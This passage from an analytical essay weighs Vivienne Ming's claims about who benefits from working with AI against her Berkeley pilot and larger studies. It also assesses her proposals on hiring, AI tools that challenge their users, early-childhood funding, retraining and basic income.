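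The brain recordings are even weaker evidence. Midway through the study, a Berkeley lab tested seven volunteers with electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity through the scalp. Automators had about 43% less gamma activity, a fast brain rhythm, than people working without AI. Ming treats gamma as a sign of mental effort, but acknowledges in the paper that other researchers dispute this. She says she reports the result only to motivate a proper study.

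### What Ming told the press

Ming has been much less careful in interviews. She told Lichtenberg that the drop in gamma was like going from a hard math problem to watching TV, but data from seven people can't support that comparison.

Her figures for the Cyborgs are also lower than the paper's 21%. She told UC San Diego that about 10% of the Berkeley students became Cyborgs, and she told Worth that 5% of people are Cyborgs and the other 95% will be worse off. Her April 2026 Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *Is AI Cannibalizing Human Intelligence?*, puts the share at 5% to 10% of teams. She may be guessing that Cyborgs are rarer outside Berkeley, as Lichtenberg's article suggests, but the pilot doesn't test that. The difference matters a lot for her forecast, because at 21% there would be about four times as many people ready for the best jobs as at 5%.

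Ming has also overstated the Socratic result. In one interview she said that "twice as many" students became Cyborgs, and in another that more than twice as many did, but the share rose by less than half. She also told Worth that Automators and Validators both do worse with AI than without it. That was true of the Validators, but the Automators, who were the largest group, did clearly better with AI. Passive use may still harm people's thinking in the long run, but in this experiment it made their forecasts more accurate.

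### Larger studies of who gains

The pilot lasted only a few sessions and wasn't about anyone's job. In one large workplace study, beginners gained the most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents who got an AI assistant at different times. With it, they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced got slightly faster but did slightly worse work. An earlier version of the paper (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) put the gain for novices at 34% and found signs that the AI passed on the best agents' methods.

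Ming could accept all of this. Customer support problems are mostly well-posed, since the same complaints keep coming back and someone already knows the fix. Beginners catching up with experts also fits her account of deprofessionalization. But the study limits what she can claim about AI at work in general, because people in many ordinary jobs don't need to be unusually curious to benefit.

One of the traits Ming names, perspective-taking, has better support. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used data from 667 people and found that those who were better at inferring other people's perspectives did better with AI, but no better alone. The sample is much larger than Ming's, and the result supports her view that working with AI is a separate skill. In her pilot, however, perspective-taking also helped people working without AI.

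Riedl and Weidmann also compared models, which Ming's paper does not do. GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points, and the small Llama 3.1 model raised them by 23. So Ming seems partly right that a cheap model can provide most of the benefit, but the choice of model still mattered.

Results for forecasting are more encouraging than the pilot's. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which AI help made people's forecasts more accurate even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a small minority can use such help well.

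Older research was less encouraging. Ming cites a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone as evidence that people with AI can do worse than the AI alone, as her Automators and Validators did. The studies in that review used older systems, and many people in them may have had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the same studies for features such as feedback and practice rounds, and argues that people need these to learn when to rely on their own judgment. Ming's forecasters also had little chance to learn this, because they had to submit their answers before anyone knew the outcomes.

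Whether people improve with practice matters to Ming's argument about supply, and the evidence is mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI raises performance on the task at hand, while later performance without AI stays flat or falls. The result depends heavily on how people interact with the AI, which fits Ming's distinction between copying and arguing. But the paper also notes that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues thought the support agents might have learned from their assistant. Ming's essay describes students doing "worse on everything afterward", which is a stronger claim than either finding.

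### Can AI do the ill-posed part?

In Ming's notes on the Cyborgs, the person explored the ill-posed part of a question, such as what might intervene or what the market had missed, while the model worked from the data. If AI learns to do that exploring, curiosity may no longer be worth much to employers, even if it worked well in 2025.

AI forecasters have already improved a great deal since the pilot. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the systems weren't competing against people forecasting at the same time. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment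 sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer.

A live contest gave a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

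So the Cyborgs' small lead over the AI models of 2025 is weak evidence of whether they would add anything to the best systems now. Their advantage may last longer on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI did much worse on these about a year earlier, and experts he spoke to thought it was still behind top superforecasters on them. Businesses often ask conditional questions, such as what will happen if they raise a price or close a factory.

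Research is a harder test for Ming, since scientists are about as close as any profession to her creative problem-solvers. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code. They also recruited 24 human experts to do the same, with at least two per problem. Compared with the best human attempt at each problem, the best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

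The TasteVal problems had clear questions but no clear way to answer them, so they are ill-posed by Ming's definition. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in the 540 model submissions they checked, or in the human submissions, so the objection that the AI only recombined known methods would apply to the humans too.

The experts still had some advantages. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check. The problems also came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. The models also didn't have to decide which problems were worth solving, the skill that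 Ming's phrase "problem explorer" emphasizes.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing that skill by comparing more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the work that human researchers in the same fields went on to do. The AI fell well short of the human communities, and generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. But it struggled more to turn a research direction into a concrete approach than to find the direction. Ming might have expected the reverse. The test uses human choices as the standard, so a good idea that no researcher pursued would count against the AI.

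Even where experts still outperform AI, employers may not pay for the difference. An attempt at a TasteVal problem cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, so a lab could buy 32 AI attempts for the price of one human attempt. That is a bargain if the lab can pick out the best attempt without an expert, but much less useful otherwise.

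## What does Ming ask employers and governments to do?

Ming doesn't expect higher pay to produce many more creative workers, so most of her proposals are about developing such people and noticing the ones who already exist. Employers and AI companies could act on some of these proposals this year, but governments would have to wait 20 years or more to see whether others had worked.

### Hiring for meta-learning

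Ming wants employers to pay less attention to skills and degrees and more to what she calls meta-learning, which her book defines as "the deeper abilities that enable learning itself". She includes general cognitive ability, mindset, emotional regulation, creativity and metacognition, which is the ability to monitor your own thinking. She compares skills to tools and says employers should look for the craftsman, who can master whatever tool comes next.

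Gild's software searched for overlooked people by evaluating everyone in its data for every job, while a recruiter searching by hand can consider only a few. Ming told Costa that the software suggested perhaps 100 names and left the choice to the employer. Silicon Valley Watcher's *Gild Says Algorithms Can Lift People Out Of Poverty* reports that the software took into account the code people had posted online and the words they used to describe their skills, but also credentials such as their school and current employer.

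A system like this needs a clear measure of good performance to learn from, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Mind Your Social Presence* warns that many jobs don't have one. Programmers at least produce code that can be assessed. A measure is probably hardest to find for those who work on ill-posed problems, the people Ming most wants employers to identify.

Ming has also become less confident that software can make hiring fair. A press release from her time at Gild, *Tweeting4Change.com Talks to Dr. Vivienne Ming, Chief Scientist at Gild*, presents algorithms as the best way to remove bias from hiring. In Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights' *Charting The Course*, she says it is impossible to rid AI of bias and cites research in which chatbots were more likely to match speakers of African American English with lower-paying jobs.

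### Do skills predict anything?

Ming writes that research has shown "rather dramatically" that knowledge, skills, grades and degrees "simply aren't predictive" of employability and other life outcomes. Psychologists have studied a narrower question for decades by correlating results on hiring tests with later job performance.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that most hiring tests predict job performance less well than researchers had believed. Earlier reviews had raised their estimates because employers hire only the high scorers, which hides part of a test's value. But about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job and had almost never been hired using that test, so the adjustment was usually much too large.

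The correlations below come from the follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). The last column converts each one into the chance that someone who scores in the top half on the measure will also be in the top half for job performance, which would be 50% for a useless measure. The conversion assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

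| Measure | Correlation with job performance | Chance of top-half performance |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| General cognitive ability | 0.31 (later revised to 0.23) | 60% (57%) |
| Emotional intelligence (personality-based) | 0.30 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% |
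| Openness to experience | 0.06 | 52% |

Ming's claim is wrong about knowledge and skills, at least for job performance. Job-knowledge tests rank second in the table, and work samples, which test skill directly, rank third. Her claim is more accurate about experience, which predicts almost nothing, and emotional intelligence, which predicts performance about as well as cognitive ability does. But openness to experience, the broad personality trait closest to curiosity, ranks last. Ming also told GLG that "interviews tell you nothing about who you should hire". That is fair, if exaggerated, about casual interviews, but structured interviews, which ask every candidate the same planned questions, are the best predictor in the table.

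Ming could fairly reply that employers can't use a job-knowledge test on beginners who will learn the work after they start, and that the figure for those tests comes entirely from people already in the job. She could add that these studies describe jobs as they were before AI could supply most of the knowledge. If she is right about the future, the ranking could change, but the data don't show that yet. For now, employers don't have to choose between measures, because Sackett and colleagues found that combinations of up to five common ones had an average correlation of 0.47 with performance.

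Employers also have a fairness reason to look beyond knowledge tests. The average gap between white and Black test-takers is 0.54 standard deviations on job-knowledge tests, but 0.23 in structured interviews and 0.22 on personality-based tests of emotional intelligence. An employer who relied on knowledge tests alone would turn away more Black applicants. Structured interviews could also give slightly better predictions.

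Ming told Lewis Silkin that employers should also hire for the team, choosing the person who adds what it lacks rather than the best individual candidate. Her nonprofit is building the Matchmaker, a tool that maps who talks to whom in an organization and suggests connections to add or remove. She offers no results from it, and employees may not want software analyzing their messages.

### Rewarding failure

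Ming wants managers to reward employees for working hard on ideas that would matter a great deal if right, even when the ideas turn out to be wrong. She said in Alchemist Accelerator's *How to Use AI to Build Better Thinkers, Teams, & Companies* (2026) that in an ideally intelligent company most people would be wrong most of the time.

Her evidence is a study she and her wife did of students' posts in an online course forum. Their software could predict final grades from the first week's posts. B students gave correct answers, while A students tried ideas out on new cases and were often wrong. For example, they asked what a lesson about auto workers' unions meant for nurses. Ming says that trying ideas out in this way also predicted earlier graduation and a better-paid first job.

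The forum gave full credit for any post, so mistakes there carried no penalty, unlike mistakes in a hospital or a law firm. The A students may also have explored because they already understood the basics. If so, urging B students to be wrong more often would do little for them. The result also fits poorly with Ming's claim about grades, because if one habit leads to both high grades and good pay, grades probably predict pay to some extent.

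### Tools that make work harder

Ming asks AI developers to build in productive friction, so that a tool questions and challenges its users instead of handing them an answer. She does this herself with what she calls the Nemesis prompt. She writes a chapter, tells Google's Gemini that it is her lifelong enemy, and asks it to find every mistake. Then she tells it to be a bored reader and point out where it lost interest.

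She also has a good test for any tool, which she gives to engineering students at Berkeley as a design problem. She asks how they would change a navigation app so that people who switch it off find their way better than they did before using it. Her own answer is to look at the app's route and then try to beat it with local knowledge.

In support, Ming cites a study in which doctors became worse at colonoscopies once their AI assistance was turned off. She also says that students never learn anything from an AI tutor that gives answers, and that students with an AI tutor outperform those without AI only if the tutor just asks questions. Her claim about tutors that give answers goes further than the findings of the controlled experiments discussed earlier, which depended heavily on how people used the AI.

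However, people dislike such tools. Users of Ming's question-asking model gave it very low ratings, and a company that sells such a tool will lose customers to one that just gives the answer. Schools and employers could buy the tools on users' behalf, as they already buy textbooks and training. But Ming forecasts that employers will choose a cheap operator over a skilled doctor, so it's hard to see why they would pay for software that slows people down.

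They might if the benefit were large and visible. Ming told Lewis Silkin that ordinary use of AI makes people perhaps 20–30% more productive, while being challenged makes her "multiples better". The second estimate is her impression of her own writing. Friction also wastes time when the answer is right and nobody needs to learn from it, so a well-designed tool would probably ask questions only when a decision needs judgment.

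### Measuring people and AI together

Ming told UC San Diego that the AI industry is "measuring the wrong thing" because its benchmarks test what a model can do alone. A tool with productive friction would score badly on those benchmarks by design. She wants developers to measure how well people perform with the model, which would give developers a reason to build tools that improve the user.

Her main evidence is the Berkeley pilot, which didn't compare people who had different models. She told UC San Diego that the choice of model didn't matter, but told Alchemist Accelerator that there was "a detectable difference" too small to care about. Ming also has a professional stake in the question. INSEAD's *Vivienne Ming* lists her as chief scientist of Possibility Sciences, where she works on systems that combine human and machine intelligence.

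Measuring teams could also backfire on her. In the pilot, people with AI did worse on average than any of the models alone, and a manager who saw only that result would remove the people. The proposal is still a good one, because the same data would also show that Validators made results worse and Cyborgs made them better, which no benchmark of the model alone could show.

### Paying for early childhood

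Ming's main request to governments is to spend much more on young children. In 2017 she told Costa that raw cognitive ability is largely set between the ages of five and eight, though emotional and social abilities keep developing throughout life. She cited the Nobel Prize-winning economist James Heckman, who put the return on high-quality childcare at 14% a year. She said children are a better investment than any financial product.

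The figure comes from *Quantifying the Life-cycle Benefits of a Prototypical Early Childhood Program* (García, Heckman and colleagues, 2017), which studied two closely related programs in North Carolina. In the 1970s, researchers there began randomly assigning disadvantaged, mostly Black children to free, education-focused childcare from eight weeks to five years old. It ran for more than nine hours a day, 50 weeks a year, and cost $18,514 per child per year in 2014 dollars. The analysis compares about 75 children who got a place with about 80 who didn't.

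The estimated return is 13.7% a year, with a plausible range of 8.0% to 18.3%. This is the interest rate a bank would have to pay on the program's cost to produce the same benefits at the same dates. Each dollar spent brought $7.30 in benefits, after discounting later benefits by 3% a year. The benefits include the children's higher earnings, better health and lower crime, and their mothers' earnings, since free childcare let the mothers work or study.

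Much of the $7.30 is a forecast. Participants were in their mid-30s at the last follow-up, so García and colleagues used data on other people to estimate the rest of their lives. Each dollar returned $3.19 when they counted benefits only up to age 30, and $1.52 when they counted only up to age 21. The program seems to have been worth its cost even by age 21, but more than half of the $7.30 comes after age 30.

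A much larger trial in Tennessee found the opposite of what Ming would hope. In *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior*, Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022) followed 2,990 children from low-income families who had applied to state preschools with too few places. A random draw decided who got an offer. By sixth grade, the children with offers had lower test scores, worse attendance and more disciplinary trouble than the others.

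*Unsettled Science on Longer-run Effects of Early Education* (García and Heckman, 2024) calls the Tennessee trial badly flawed. Researchers asked for parents' consent only after the draw, and in the first group 46% of parents with an offer agreed, compared with 32% of those without one. That could distort results for the families who consented. But according to Vanderbilt University, which ran the trial, consent determined only which children entered a smaller group of 1,076 for extra testing. The results for all 2,990 children came from state school records.

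Their other objection is that 27% of the comparison children went to a different preschool, which would make the state program look less useful than it was. This could hide a benefit, but it would explain harm only if the other preschools were much better. The same objection applies to the North Carolina programs, where about 75% of the comparison children had some other formal childcare, though generally of lower quality.

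The better defense of Ming's proposal is that Tennessee's program was much shorter and less expensive than North Carolina's. Tennessee spent $86 million on just over 18,000 children in 2018–19, or about $4,800 each for one year at age four. North Carolina's programs cost about $93,000 per child over five years, nearly 20 times as much. Even in Heckman's work, preschool for three- and four-year-olds has a lower estimated return. The Heckman Equation's *FAQ for The Lifecycle Benefits of an Influential Early Childhood Program* gives a return of 7–10% for the Perry Preschool program, an earlier trial that is also celebrated.

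Other modern results are mixed. *Investigating the Long Term Effects of Early Childhood Education*, from Teachers College, Columbia University, describes a review of four rigorous evaluations of public preschool. Boston's program raised high-school graduation rates, Tennessee's did harm, and the other two made no difference. Whitaker, Burchinal and colleagues suggest that teaching has changed since the 1960s and 70s and that children who miss out on a place have better alternatives than they did then. If so, a government that copied the North Carolina programs exactly might still get less than 14%.

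None of these trials tested whether children grew up to be better at ill-posed problems. Higher earnings and better health are good reasons to pay for childcare with or without AI, but they are only indirect evidence that it would produce Ming's creative workers. A baby who enrolled in 2027 would not reach the job market until the late 2040s, which is why Ming thinks governments will have to pay for most of the childcare.

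### What schools should teach

Ming would also change what older children do in class. Schools mostly set clearly defined problems and grade students on reproducing the answer, which they can now get from a phone. She wants teachers to reward good questions, set problems where the question itself is unclear, and have students keep a "failure diary" in which they connect their mistakes to what they learned. Ming has sold educational technology through her company Socos.

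Such work is hard to grade fairly, and students can't explore a subject they know nothing about. Ming accepts the second point more readily than she used to. In 2017 she asked why schools were teaching programming at all. In 2026 she told UC San Diego that children still need the fundamentals, and told Alchemist Accelerator that people become good at ill-posed problems only by working on well-posed ones. Her proposal is now more sensible but less radical, since schools would keep much of what they teach and add harder, messier problems.

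### Retraining adults

Ming has little faith in short courses for people who lose their jobs. She writes that no online course or six-week program can teach meta-learning, and she told Alchemist Accelerator that turning a 30-year-old coal miner into a Google programmer was always "a fantasy". The miner is only an example, and an extreme one, because most retraining is for jobs closer to the worker's old one.

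A course can prepare someone for one job without changing how they learn. In American randomized trials, some training programs have raised earnings for years. These programs screened applicants, trained them for one industry such as health care or information technology, and then helped them find work. They usually took months rather than six weeks. Sackett and colleagues also point out that it is much easier for people to improve their job knowledge by studying than to change their ability or personality. Ming would reply that AI will soon take the new job too, but a few years of better pay are still worth having.

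Attempts to change traits directly have been less impressive. Large randomized trials have tested short lessons in growth mindset, the belief that people can improve their abilities through effort. The gains in grades were small at best, and mostly among students who were already struggling. This supports Ming's doubts about quick courses, but it should also make her less confident about the alternative, because mindset is on her list of meta-learning abilities. She writes that "we do know how to develop it over time", but trials of lessons lasting an hour or so can neither support nor refute a claim about years of upbringing.

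Ming is more hopeful about teaching people to use AI well. She told Lewis Silkin that working like a Cyborg is "a learnable skill" and that employers could build "some basic trainings" around it. She compared it to a professor's skill in guiding graduate students who know more facts than the professor does. If she's right, the number of people who work well with AI could grow much faster than she assumes in her forecast.

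### Income, work and the pace of AI

When Costa asked whether a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, should be part of the answer, Ming said it "certainly could be". She liked the idea of freeing people from having to take a bad job to pay the rent or care for a sick relative. But she didn't think money would give people a purpose or a sense of control over their lives, and she doubted that the rich would still be happy to pay everyone else 20 years later.

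The point about purpose supports doing more than sending checks, but it isn't a reason to withhold them. Suppose a travel agent earning $50,000 goes down three steps of Ming's staircase, to $25,600. A basic income of $1,000 a month would replace about half of what she lost and might let her take a longer course. The worry about whether the rich will keep paying is more serious, but it applies equally to funding childcare, whose benefits take decades to appear.

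By 2026 Ming was also proposing public work. She told Alchemist Accelerator that most people aren't ready for the change she expects, and that the United States could rebuild every bridge and hire anyone who wants "the dignity of work". Public work addresses her concern about purpose better than a basic income does. She gives no cost, though, and bridge-building needs skills and physical strength that many former office workers don't have.

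Ming doesn't want laws that slow AI down. She writes that it's "not even clear that this is an option", because nobody could enforce it, and that schools, governments and markets must keep pace instead. Yet her figures show them falling further behind. In 2017 her figures were 20 years to build a person and two years to build a new kind of AI, and in 2026 they were 30 years and six months. If the gap is the problem, slower adoption would help, and governments can slow adoption without stopping research. For example, a rule that a doctor must approve every AI diagnosis would delay the use of low-paid operators with ultrasound wands.

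She also told Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights, a nonprofit on whose board she sits, that "access to artificial intelligence, acting unambiguously on your behalf, should be a civil right," comparing it to access to a lawyer or doctor. She doesn't say who would pay or what the right would require. The comparison with lawyers, who have a legal duty to their clients, suggests that a government could impose a similar duty on companies whose AI advises people about jobs or medical care. But if Ming is right that only a small minority use AI well, access alone would do little for everyone else.
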